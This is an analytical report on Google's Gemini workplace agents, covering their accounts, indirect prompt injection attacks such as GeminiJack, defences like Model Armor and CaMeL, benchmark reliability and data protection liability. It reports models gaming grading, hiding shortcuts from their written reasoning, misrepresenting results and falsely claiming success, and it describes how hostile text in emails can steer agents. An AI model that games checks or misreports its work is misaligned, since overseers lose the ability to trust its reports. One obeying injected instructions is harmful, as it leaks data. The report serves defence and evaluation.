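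Google also hasn't said publicly whether each account needs its own licence, or whether an administrator can turn off one service for an agent, such as Gmail, and leave the others on. Administrators can turn services on or off for people by department or group, according to Google Workspace's *Turn Gemini Enterprise on or off for users*. If coworker agents have ordinary accounts, an administrator might be able to put them in one group and turn off Gmail for that group. The "Trusted" and "Blocked" settings for Gemini Enterprise agents don't let administrators turn off individual services.

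The most important open question is whether agents accept mail from outside the company by default. A renewals agent would be more useful if Norwood could write to it directly, but then anyone who guessed its address, including an attacker, could send it text. Many companies already restrict outside mail to certain internal addresses, and they could apply the same kind of rule to the agents' domain if Google supports it. A company should find out the default before it creates its first coworker agent, because addresses such as `renewals@` and `invoices@` are easy to guess.

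### When the agent's owner leaves

Suppose the sales manager who owns the renewals agent resigns and the company closes the manager's account. The agent can keep working because it has its own account. This is an advantage of the arrangement, but it also means the agent can go on emailing customers with nobody responsible for it.

This could happen often in a large company. If a company has 2,000 coworker agents spread evenly among their owners, and 15% of those owners leave each year, about 300 agents a year will need a new owner or have to be removed. Because Google links each agent to a named owner, administrators can easily find these agents if the personnel department tells them who has left. Google doesn't appear to have described what automatically happens to a coworker agent when its owner's account closes.

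To keep the agent, the company should name a new owner before the old one leaves. The new owner needs to know what the agent does, which jobs it has under way and which files people have shared with it. The company should deal separately with any access the agent had through the departing manager, because closing the manager's Workspace account may not cancel a permission the manager gave in another company's program, such as Jira. Administrators can see and revoke this access in Google Cloud's store for agents' credentials, but the agent may then fail at a task that no one realized depended on it.

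Removing the agent takes more steps than deleting it. A careful administrator would:

1. Stop its current and scheduled jobs.
2. Move any files the team needs out of the agent's storage.
3. Revoke the access it borrowed from employees and any API keys it used.
4. Redirect its email address, in case a customer writes to it.
5. Delete the agent and its account.
6. Remove its permissions in Google Cloud by hand.

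Google Cloud states that deleting an agent leaves its permissions in the company's policies as "inactive grants", so removing them is a separate last step that is easy to miss. A new agent can't inherit these permissions, even if it has the same name and code, because it gets a new identity. After a few years of deletions, however, an administrator reviewing access to the payroll database might have to read through dozens of entries for agents that no longer exist, and could easily overlook an entry for one that does.

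## Hidden instructions in emails and documents

If the agent accepts outside mail, an attacker who guesses its address, such as `renewals@agents.company.com`, may be able to control it without a password. In this attack, called prompt injection, the attacker sends a message that looks like a customer's but contains instructions for the agent, which the agent may follow. An attacker can also share malicious content with a user, who then refers to it in a request without realising what it contains, according to Google's Workspace help pages. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and it is the main danger for an agent that reads other people's emails and documents.

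### Why a model can mistake text for an order

Most software can keep commands and data apart. When someone types a name into a web form, a well-written program passes it to the database in a slot reserved for data. The database then stores the name even if it looks like a command.

A language model has no such slot. Suppose *s* is the company's standing instructions, *r* is the sales manager's request and *e* is an email from Norwood. The software joins them into one sequence of tokens, and the model computes

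P(next token | *s*, *r*, *e*).

The tokens in the email affect the result through the same calculation as those in the manager's request. A model that ignored the email couldn't summarise it. Developers put markers around each part to show where it came from, and train the model to prioritise the company's and the user's instructions. This makes the model less likely to follow an order in an email, but no software enforces the priority.

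Better markers wouldn't fully solve the problem, because ordinary business mail is full of legitimate instructions. Norwood might write, "Please send the revised quote by Friday." The agent should prepare the quote if the manager asked it to deal with Norwood's requests, but not if the manager asked only for a summary. It therefore has to work out what the manager wanted.

Adversa AI's *Google Workspace Gemini Agent Security Risks* describes the problem in the Gemini assistant that Workspace had before October. By default, emails, shared documents, calendar invitations and chat messages from outsiders enter the same context as everything else, whether or not they are trustworthy. Adversa AI sells security services and has an interest in stressing such risks, but this risk follows from how language models work.

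### Private data, outside material and a way to send

If an agent reads a malicious web page but has no confidential data and no tools, the worst result is a bad answer. An attacker can steal information when the agent has access to private data, reads material from outsiders and can send something out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. A coworker agent with a mailbox can easily meet all three conditions:

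| Condition | How the renewals agent meets it | What happens if the company removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Colleagues share contracts, discounts and account plans with it. | It can't prepare a renewal. |
| Outside material | Customers send it emails and attachments. | Staff have to read customers' messages and enter the facts themselves. |
| A way to send | It can use Gmail and perhaps Slack. | Staff have to send every message themselves. |

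Blocking outside mail to the agent's address removes only part of the second condition. A colleague may still forward Norwood's email or save its attachment in a shared folder, and the attacker's text then arrives from a trusted account. Poehnelt, who used to work on Google Workspace, warns in *Protect Gmail AI Agents with Model Armor* that developers who connect a model to an inbox inadvertently trust it. Poehnelt recommends treating all of Gmail as an untrusted source.

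The three conditions don't have to occur in the same job either. On Monday the agent might read a malicious attachment and save a false "preference" from it in memory. On Thursday, in a job that involves no outside material, it might retrieve that preference and send a confidential file to the wrong person. A sub-agent can also spread an attack if it reads the attachment and includes the attacker's instruction in its summary for the coordinator. A rule applied to each job or sub-agent separately would miss both attacks.

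An attacker who wants to cause damage needs even less. The agent only has to read the attacker's text and have permission to make the change, such as deleting files or marking a deal as agreed. Mandiant, Google's own security consultancy, warns in *AI risk and resilience* (2026) that a single poisoned data source can turn a trusted agent into a route for exploring a company's systems.

### GeminiJack

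The clearest documented case in Google's workplace products is GeminiJack, a flaw in Gemini Enterprise that the security company Noma disclosed on 8 December 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*, an attacker only had to send or share a specially prepared email, calendar invitation or document. Nobody at the company had to open it. When an employee later asked Gemini Enterprise an ordinary question on the same topic, such as budgets, the system retrieved the attacker's file along with legitimate ones and followed the instructions in it. The employee still got the information they asked for and had no obvious reason to suspect anything.

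The flaw exposed emails, calendar entries and company documents, and an attacker could have made the system search for files that mentioned salaries or legal matters. The damage could spread this far because a company chooses the data sources in advance and the system then has persistent access to them for every query, as Noma's researchers explain in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. A question about budgets could therefore give the attacker access to unrelated mail.

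SC Media reports that the information reached the attacker's domain when the employee's browser tried to load an image. A company could therefore have been exposed even if it had removed the system's permission to send email. When a company checks whether an agent can send information out, the check has to cover web links, images and anything else that makes a computer contact an outside server.

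Noma reported the flaw in June 2025, according to SC Media (SecurityWeek gives May), and worked with Google to resolve it by November. Rankiteo's *Noma Security* reports that Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search, a related search product, interact with the systems that index and retrieve documents. Noma told SC Media that Google hadn't disclosed the technical details, so outsiders can't tell whether the change protects against similar attacks or only this one.

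Noma sells protection against such attacks, but Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that Noma's description was accurate, so this is stronger evidence than most suppliers' warnings. Noma demonstrated the theft in a test environment, and SecurityWeek mentions no real victims.

Researchers have also got past newer defences in Google's consumer products. Kaspersky's *Attacks on Gemini* describes two studies by the security company SafeBreach, in which malicious text reached the Gemini assistant through a calendar invitation and through ordinary text messages. Both times the assistant took actions that its user hadn't authorised, despite several layers of filters. The second study, reported in June in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* (Fadilpašić, 2026), used notifications on Android phones. These results don't measure the security of the Gemini agent, which can connect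 to dozens of sources, but they show that each new source of text gives attackers another way in.

Nobody appears to have published a security test of the Gemini agent since its launch in October 2026, but this is weak evidence that the agent is safe because it is still in private preview.

### Training the model to resist

Google trains Gemini to ignore instructions in the material it reads and carry on with the user's task. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes a cycle:

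1. Google's staff, automated attack programs and outside researchers look for new attacks.
2. Google reproduces each one and adds it to a catalogue.
3. Software generates variants of the attacks.
4. Developers use some of the variants to retrain the defences and keep others back for testing.
5. Google runs simulated attacks on Gmail, Docs and other programs with and without the new defence, and compares the results.

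Gavish writes that this training has reduced the success rate of attacks without making Gemini less efficient at normal work, but gives no success rates from before or after. The comparison in the last step would produce those rates, which customers need.

Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, has published figures for older models. Its researchers set up simulated conversations in which a model had private information and a tool for sending it. The attacker controlled one item that the model would read, and succeeded if the model sent the information to the attacker. Automated programs wrote the attacks and revised their wording based on the results. The researchers then tried the attacks on 500 new scenarios.

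Training helped, but unevenly. One type of attack succeeded in 98% of scenarios against Gemini 2.0 Flash and in 31% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had received the new training. Another type succeeded in 4% of scenarios against Gemini 2.5 Flash but in 64% against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testing only the second attack on Flash could have suggested that training had nearly solved the problem.

These figures are from 2025 and don't show how well Gemini 4 resists attacks. But if models differ this much, the choice of model affects security as well as cost, and Google hasn't said whether Smart Routing takes this into account when a job involves outside mail. If a customer chooses Claude, resistance depends on Anthropic's training, not Google's.

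Tests with a fixed list of attacks usually make a defence look stronger than it is, because a real attacker can change tactics. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tried adaptive attacks on twelve published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the designers of most had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

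Such tests can also exaggerate the danger. The researchers could try an attack many times and see how the system responded, whereas someone who emails a stranger's agent may never learn what happened. Still, a determined attacker could buy the same product and practise on it. Repeated attempts matter even without feedback. If each attempt has a chance *p* of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is

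1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each message has a 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker who sends 100 messages has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Resisting 99% of attacks is therefore not enough to protect a public email address, even though a 99% success rate would be excellent in most areas of AI.

### Filters such as Model Armor

A filter examines text before the model reads it or after the model writes it. Model Armor, the filter that companies can turn on in Agent Gateway, works with any model. According to Google Cloud, it also protects against "tool poisoning", in which an attacker tampers with a tool that the agent uses. In one Google example, a customer submits a warranty claim through a website, and Model Armor checks the text and masks personal information before an agent receives it. Google described in June 2025 how Workspace's own filters screen emails and files for malicious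 instructions.

Google doesn't appear to have published a detection rate for Model Armor, and customers would also need to know how often the filter blocks harmless messages. Suppose a company receives 20,000 emails a day, two of which are attacks, and its filter catches 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 0.5% of normal mail. Each day it would raise about 100 false alarms and about two real ones. Staff would soon stop checking the alarms carefully, or someone would make the filter less sensitive.

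Some attacks also contain nothing that a filter could recognise. A polite request to copy a new adviser into the correspondence looks like normal business, and often is. A filter could not distinguish an attack from a genuine request without information about whether Norwood really has a new adviser.

Model Armor may also not scan emails that the Gemini agent opens inside Gmail, because the agent's work in Workspace may not go through Agent Gateway. The agent would then depend on Workspace's own filters. A company in the private preview should ask Google whether Model Armor scans these emails before relying on it to protect a coworker agent's mailbox.

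### Separating commands from data

A stricter approach is to keep outside text away from the model that decides what to do. Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, published a design of this kind called CaMeL in 2025. Suppose the manager asks the agent to email Priya the end date of Norwood's contract. One model sees only this request and writes a short program, which in simplified form might be:

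```
contract = find_file("Norwood contract")
end_date = extract_date(contract)
send_email(to="Priya", text=end_date)
```

A second model reads the contract and extracts the date, but it has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from and checks the company's rules before sending anything. A malicious instruction in the contract can't add a recipient, because the model that chose the recipient never read the contract.

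An attacker could still change the date, and Priya would receive the wrong one. The design controls what the agent does with information but doesn't check whether the information is true. It also reduces how many tasks an agent can finish. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks in email, banking, travel and similar work, the system completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for a system without the defence.

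The drawback would probably be greater for the open-ended jobs that Google advertises. CaMeL works best when the request settles the steps in advance. If the manager writes "Deal with whatever Norwood has asked for", nobody can write the program until a model has read Norwood's email, so outside text has to influence the plan. Google hasn't said whether the Gemini agent separates commands and data in this way.

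### Limits on actions and human approval

Another approach is to assume that an attacker will sometimes mislead the model and to limit what can happen next. Gavish lists several fixed rules that Google uses in Workspace. The software can ask the user to confirm an action, clean up web addresses that might carry data out, or restrict which tools the agent may use in sequence. A company might, for example, require a person's approval before an agent that has read an outsider's email can write to any external address, a rule that works whether or not the model notices the attack.

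Google recommends much the same approach to developers. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes Google's design for an agent that handles refunds. The design doesn't treat instructions to the model, such as never refunding more than an order's value, as hard limits, because prompt injection can get around them and a model update can change how the model responds. It therefore puts the protection outside the model, by checking actions against fixed rules, running generated code in isolation and requiring a cryptographic signature for each change to the database. For example, a rule in ordinary code can refuse a $10,000 refund on a $100 order even if an attacker's text has persuaded the model to approve it.

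Few office tasks have limits as easy to express as a fixed limit on refunds. No simple formula determines who should receive a briefing or how much it may reveal. Google Cloud has therefore adopted a more flexible check from Eugene Bagdasarian, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and Lillian Tsai. UMass' *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* explains that the system compares each tool call with the user's intent and with plain-language rules before the call runs. If the manager asked for a summary of Norwood's email, a call that sends the contract to a stranger would not match that request. But software has to interpret the intent and the rules, so this check can fail in ways that a fixed limit can't.

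The advantage of human approval is that the manager knows what the job was for. Approval works best when the screen shows the actual recipient, the full message and every attachment, taken directly from the pending action. If the model writes the summary that the manager approves, an attacker who controls the model can also influence the summary. Approval also delays jobs that run overnight.

An approval step might not have stopped GeminiJack. The employee asked a question and got an answer, and the data left through the browser without any step that looked like sending a message. Designers can require approval only for actions they have recognised as risky.

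### Can layers of imperfect defences be enough?

Google combines all these measures. Gavish writes that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on", and that it requires defence in depth and constant updates. This stops short of saying that the layers make an agent safe.

One argument for using several layers of defence is that an attack must get past all of them. If a filter, the model's training and a final check each miss 10% of attacks, and their failures are independent, only 0.1% (0.1³) of attacks get past all three. But the failures may not be independent. If all three layers rely on language models, wording that misleads one may also mislead the others. An adaptive attacker looks for such wording, so the real rate could be much closer to 10% than to 0.1%.

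Willison and other critics conclude that the only dependable protection is to avoid the dangerous combination. An agent can't reveal a file it has no access to, whatever an attacker writes. The refund design shows that Google accepts much of this reasoning, at least for payments. For confidential data, the critics have the better argument, because nobody has shown that a filter or trained model can reliably withstand an attacker who adapts.

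Limits on access have weaknesses too. Administrators make mistakes, and the agent's work requires some dangerous actions. If the renewals agent may read the lowest acceptable price and write to Norwood, a message from Norwood could get it to reveal the price without breaking any limit. Training and filters make this less likely. They also help with the many small risks that strict limits could prevent only by making the agent useless.

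A company could split the renewals work between two agents. One would read customers' emails, without access to contracts or prices, and fill in a form with the customer's number, a request type from a fixed list and a date. The other would see the form but not the email, and would prepare the renewal for a person to send. An attacker could still trigger a false request, but couldn't pass free text to the agent with access to contracts and prices. If Norwood asked for something that didn't fit the form, an employee would have to read the email.

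## How reliably agents finish office work

Agents also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them, and there is no public figure for how often the Gemini agent does. At launch, Google published no independent measure of how many long assignments it completes correctly. As of 5 December 2026, no outside test appears to have measured this, and no preview customer appears to have published a detailed account of using the agent.

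Google's earlier workplace product had the same gap. For the AI Agent Index's *Gemini Enterprise* entry, which covers the 2025 version, researchers looked for benchmark results and third-party tests and found neither. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading them.)

The best available evidence comes from tests of other agents and of the models that can run the Gemini agent. These tests use their own tools and instructions, so the results don't apply exactly to Google's agent. It could do better because of its skills and memory, or worse if Smart Routing sends a hard task to a weak model.

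### What Google's customer figures count

Google's figures from large customers, like its overall adoption figures, concern its earlier products.

| Google's figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 90% of the Fortune 100 use Gemini Enterprise | Companies with at least some use | How many employees use it, and for what |
| BNP Paribas, a French bank, offers an assistant to more than 65,000 staff | People who can open the assistant | How many do, and how often its answers are right |
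| SOMPO, a Japanese insurance group, has built more than 10,000 agents | Agents created | How many are still in use, and how well they work |
| Bradesco, a Brazilian bank, cut a document review from an hour to five minutes | Time per review | How many errors the reviews contain, and whether the five minutes include a person's check |

Bradesco's figure of 55 minutes saved per review is the most useful because it concerns a specific task. If each mistake took three hours to fix, mistakes would have to occur in about 31% of reviews to cancel the saving. But a bank that overlooks a clause in a loan agreement could lose far more than three hours' work, so the error rate matters more than the speed.

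### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, built the index. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) explains that an agent gets the client's brief and the necessary files. Experts then judge whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's. The freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on a project, and clients paid about $600.

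The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 5.5, which customers can choose for the Gemini agent, scored about 21%.

Better test conditions explain little of this progress. The first agents had only an hour for each project and lacked some of the relevant software. According to Brand and Burnham, the organisers had fixed both problems before they tested Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored only 4%. Most of the rise since then must have come from better models or better use of them.

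However, even the best agent falls short of the freelancer on almost 60% of projects. The projects also differ from most office work. Many involve product animations, interior designs or videos, and the brief contains everything the agent needs. The Norwood briefing is easier to produce than an animation, but the agent has to find the facts in several programs and work out which to trust.

Scores depend heavily on such differences. In February 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 4%, while Brand and Burnham found best scores of 30% on APEX-Agents and 74% on GDPval. GDPval, from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations, and its tasks take a professional about seven hours. APEX-Agents covers banking, consulting and law, and its tasks take about two hours. Scores on APEX-Agents were much lower even though its tasks were shorter, probably because its folders contain many irrelevant files and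 its designers revised the tasks to make them harder for models.

When earlier models lost to professionals on GDPval, it was mainly because they formatted their work poorly or didn't follow instructions exactly, according to One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*. A manager would notice bad formatting at once, but might not notice that the agent had ignored an instruction to leave out forecasts.

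### Tasks across several office programs

The tasks in *AutomationBench* are closer to what Google advertises. Shepard and Salimans (2026) introduced the benchmark in April for Zapier, whose software connects other companies' programs. Each task creates a small simulated business with customer records, mail, calendars and spreadsheets. The agent receives one message and then works alone, unable to ask questions.

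Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* gives an example in which the agent must record a sale to Meridian Corp and notify the right team. To do so, it has to:

- choose the right record from three customers with similar names;
- ignore old rows in the spreadsheets for exchange rates and customer tiers;
- find the email that explains which team handles which tier;
- notice an urgent support case that belongs to Meridian's parent company.

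Zapier's software then makes six checks on the final data. Three of them confirm that the wrong teams received no notice, so an agent can't succeed by emailing everyone. It fails the task if it fails any of the checks.

In April, even the best models completed fewer than 10% of tasks. Google's models have since taken many of the top places on Zapier's leaderboard. Zapier tests models on more than 600 tasks that it keeps private. Gemini 4 Argon completed 68% of the tasks in operations, 58% in sales, 45% in customer support and 39% in human resources, but was not in the top two in marketing or finance. In a later version of the leaderboard, Gemini 4 Neon completed 65% of the finance tasks and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed 43% of the human resources tasks.

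This is rapid progress, but few companies would accept an employee who got four in ten finance or sales tasks wrong. The test may understate the Gemini agent's reliability because the agent can stop and ask a colleague, though it may also be too easy because the simulated business doesn't change over several days while the agent waits for replies.

Strict grading, which fails a task if any objective is missed, explains part of the failure rate. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs its own version of the test and found that Gemini 4 Carbon completed 94% of the individual objectives. If a task had six objectives and each had an independent 94% chance of success, the agent would complete the whole task 69% of the time (0.94⁶). The partial score matters more for work such as a briefing, which is still useful with one weak paragraph. When a single mistake is unacceptable,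 such as sending a customer another customer's invoice, the strict score matters more.

An average score also doesn't show whether an agent is consistent. A score of 50% could mean that the agent always succeeds at half the tasks, or that it succeeds at each task half the time. A company could hand over the half that works in the first case, but would have to check everything in the second. If an agent had a 60% chance of getting each weekly sales report right, independent of the others, it would get four in a row right only 13% of the time.

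*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a benchmark of 507 tasks in areas such as travel, insurance and IT support. Simulated users often leave out information the agent needs, and the agent must update the right records without causing side effects.

Google's lead doesn't extend to every kind of professional work. GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 difficult tasks in fields that include finance, law and chip design. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 16.4% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 10.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon, the highest-scoring Google model. A company should give more weight to AutomationBench if it wants customer records updated, and to GDPx if it wants legal analysis.

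### Work judged by an employer's standard

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research. It grades each result against a list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%.

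Epoch considered the results a failure because it would have rejected or revised every one of them if an employee had submitted them. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. A manager who read only the conclusion would have had no reason to doubt it.

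In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that six newer models still fell short of Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that scored highest on its general index of AI capabilities.

These results come from one small research organisation, Epoch, and its choice of tasks makes the models look slightly worse than they are. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that work. If researchers drop tasks once models can do them, their tests will keep showing failure even as companies become able to hand over more work.

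### Why long jobs go wrong more often

If an agent has a probability *p* of getting each step of a job right, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting all *n* steps right is *p*ⁿ. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step would finish a 50-step job without a mistake about 61% of the time, and a 200-step job about 13% of the time. To finish 95% of 50-step jobs without a mistake, it would need to be right about 99.9% of the time at each step.

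Fifty steps is realistic for one task. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.5 averaged 49 tool calls per AutomationBench task and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 35. A job that runs for two days could take many more.

Fortunately, many mistakes don't ruin a job. If the agent misspells "Norwood" in a search and gets no results, it can search again. Suppose software checks every step, detects a share *d* of the mistakes and has the agent retry once, with a probability *r* that the retry works. The chance that a step ends up right is then

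*p* + (1 − *p*)*dr*.

For 50 steps at 99%, and a check that never rejects correct work, this gives:

| Share of mistakes detected | Chance that a retry works | Chance that all 50 steps end up right |
|---|---|---|
| None | No retries | 61% |
| 50% | 99% | 78% |
| 90% | 99% | 95% |
| 90% | 20% | 66% |

The last row shows why retrying can fail. A retry usually fixes a mistake caused by a brief network failure, but it often won't help if the agent mistook a forecast for actual sales, because the same model may misread the file again. In that case, the agent needs something new, such as a different source, a stronger model or an answer from Priya in finance.

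*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests error recovery separately from six other abilities, including logging in and keeping track of earlier steps. It does this because a single pass or fail doesn't show whether an agent recovered from a login error or never encountered any error.

The first calculation wrongly assumes that steps are independent, but correcting this doesn't always lower the success rate. Suppose an agent does 98% of its jobs perfectly, and in the other 2% it starts from the wrong file and gets half the steps wrong. It still gets 99% of steps right overall, but 98% of its jobs succeed instead of 61%, though each failed job has errors throughout. A company therefore has to measure whole jobs, because the success rate for single steps can't show how many jobs will succeed.

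### When the agent reports success

Developers train models partly by grading their attempts at tasks. A model can sometimes get a good grade without doing the work, which researchers call specification gaming. For example, if the grade depends on whether a spreadsheet shows any errors, a model could delete the formulas that detect them.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Argon tried, in rare cases during training, to game its grading, but did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that Google built to tempt it to do so. In the grading cases, the model aimed to satisfy the check instead of doing the task, and an office job with an automatic check could present a similar opportunity. The finding doesn't show that Argon cheats on customers' work, which usually isn't graded.

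The model's written reasoning may not reveal such shortcuts. Dragan and Popa also describe a training run in which Google accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts it wrote about in its reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. So a manager who sees nothing suspicious in the reasoning shown in the task folder can't conclude that the agent took no shortcuts.

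Ordinary false reports of success are probably a bigger problem than deliberate cheating. In an analysis of older models, Zapier found that 91% of Gemini's failures on AutomationBench included a claim that the task was done, compared with 84% for GPT-5.4 and 72% for Claude Opus.

Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 jobs correctly and reports success on all 60. It also reports success on 91% of the 40 it fails, or about 36. Of its 96 reports of success, 60 are correct, so a manager who reads one can be 62% confident that the job was done correctly, up from 60% without the report. A report of failure would be much more useful, because in this example it would always be correct, but the manager would receive only about four.

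Searching for signs of deception may not help either. *Why do models task game*, a study mainly of the Chinese model DeepSeek v4 Pro, found that models often misrepresent their work without planning to deceive in their reasoning. Typically, a model writes that it will now summarise what it has done, then gives a wrong summary.

Evidence from outside the model, such as a cited spreadsheet cell, is more reliable than the model's own statements. For a customer record, a script could compare the new entry with the signed contract, but the agent shouldn't be able to edit that script. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that agents able to write and run code have many unintended ways to pass a test, and evaluators have caught models cheating.

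### How much time checking takes

Hong and colleagues point out that when work is partly right, a person still has to find and fix each mistake. Suppliers rarely include the time this takes in their figures, but researchers have measured it in a few cases.

When OpenAI developed GDPval in 2025, its researchers found that professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a result. Suppose an employee reviews every result and redoes the bad ones from scratch. If *H* is the time to do the work, *R* the time to review it and *s* the share of results that are good enough, delegating takes

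*R* + (1 − *s*)*H*

minutes of the employee's time on average. This is less than *H* only if *s* is greater than *R*/*H*, which is 27% here. If 60% of results were good enough, the average would be 271 minutes, a third less than doing everything by hand. That is a real saving, but much smaller than the time the agent spends on the job would suggest.

How much time an agent saves depends on how easily someone can check its work. A manager might check a two-page briefing in ten minutes by following its links to the sources. In a document review like Bradesco's, someone may have to read the whole document to find out whether the agent missed a clause, which is most of the original work. The bank could check only a sample, but it would then have to accept some undetected errors.

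People also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 trial, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 programming tasks. The 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output. The tools in that trial are now old, and METR's later data suggest that newer ones speed programmers up. Still, the programmers' misjudgement is a good reason to time the work instead of asking staff how much time they have saved.

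A company in the private preview could measure both accuracy and checking time by giving the agent jobs that its staff have already finished. Even if the agent completed 50 jobs without an error, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 6%, since an agent that fails 6% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 50 in a row right. By the same standard, showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 jobs without an error. Some jobs should lack a fact the agent needs, so that the only correct response is to stop and ask.

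## Data protection and responsibility for an agent's actions

When an agent's mistake harms someone outside the company, the audit log may name the agent as the account that acted. The entry helps the company trace the mistake, but it doesn't make the agent legally responsible. Even with an email address or a cryptographic identity, an agent can't own property, pay compensation or defend itself in court.

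In a January 2026 report on agents, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says that agents are not legal entities and that nobody should treat them as such, even if organisations try to blame them for errors (chapter *Data protection and privacy risks*).

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about refunds, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The ruling doesn't bind British or EU courts, but they would have little reason to decide differently.

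### An email to the wrong customer

Suppose the renewals agent summarizes Norwood's account. The summary includes the mobile number of Elena, Norwood's purchasing manager, and a note that she is on sick leave after an operation. The agent then emails the summary to Northwood, an unrelated customer.

Data protection law covers personal data, which is information about identifiable living people, such as Elena's phone number and illness. Health information also belongs to a "special category" that the law protects more strictly. Norwood's prices may be confidential, but they aren't personal data because they don't relate to an identifiable person.

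The main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has similar EU and UK versions. Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Here the employer is the controller. It should ask Northwood to delete the email, record the breach and assess the risk to Elena. It must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless a risk is unlikely. If the risk is high, it must also tell Elena.

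If the agent sent the email at 2 a.m. on Saturday and an employee noticed at 9 a.m. on Monday, the deadline would normally be 9 a.m. on Thursday. But the employer must also have reasonable means of detecting breaches, so it would struggle to defend letting an agent email customers all weekend with no alerts.

Google would normally be a processor. It must follow the employer's documented instructions, keep the data secure and report any breach it discovers to the employer without undue delay. If the agent ran on a Gemini model, Google would also be the model supplier. Whoever broke a duty, the employer has to deal with the breach, but the cause affects who is at fault:

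| Cause of the mistake | Who probably broke a duty |
|---|---|
| The agent could open every customer file but needed only contracts. | The employer, by allowing too much access |
| A manager approved the email without reading the address. | The employer, which answers for its staff |
| The model confused two similar names. | The employer, if it had no check for such a predictable error |
| Google's software ignored a file's sharing settings. | Google, by failing to keep the data secure |
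| An attacker hid instructions in an email. | The attacker, and perhaps the employer or Google if their defences were inadequate |

Elena could claim compensation from the employer. Google would be liable to her only if it had breached its duties as a data processor or gone against the employer's instructions. If both were responsible for the same damage, Elena could recover the full amount from either, and whichever paid could then claim a share from the other.

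An agent that plans its own work makes these roles less certain. A processor that decides why and how to use personal data becomes a controller for that use. An employer that says "keep our renewals on track" hasn't decided which of Elena's details to use, and Google's software selects them instead, so Google is arguably more than a processor.

The better argument is that the employer chose to delegate those decisions and can limit the agent's access or turn it off. The ICO reasons similarly that developers and organisations using agents may not fully control an agent's behaviour, but they still control whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept. This argument is weaker if Google hasn't told the employer enough to judge the risk. In 2024, the ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* asked how to divide responsibility along the AI supply chain, and the ICO asked for more evidence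 in October 2026.

Other liability laws would add little in Elena's case. New EU product liability rules cover software from 9 December 2026, but a breach of privacy alone doesn't trigger them. In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but it is a discussion draft, so it creates no duties for Google or Anthropic.

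### When Claude does the work

If the agent uses Claude, Anthropic might also receive the customer's data. At launch, Google did not say whether the content of a job reaches Anthropic, where it is kept or for how long. Google Cloud has offered Claude to developers since 2024 as a managed service on Google's own infrastructure. The Gemini agent may use the same service, but Google doesn't appear to have published terms covering these points for the agent.

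Anthropic's legal role depends on the arrangement:

- If Google runs Claude and Anthropic can't see the content, Anthropic probably has no data protection duties for Elena's details.
- If Anthropic processes the content on Google's behalf, it is a sub-processor. Google needs the employer's written authorisation, must impose equivalent duties on Anthropic and remains liable to the employer if Anthropic fails to meet them.
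- If Anthropic keeps content for purposes of its own, it is a controller for that use, and the employer needs a legal basis for disclosing the data.

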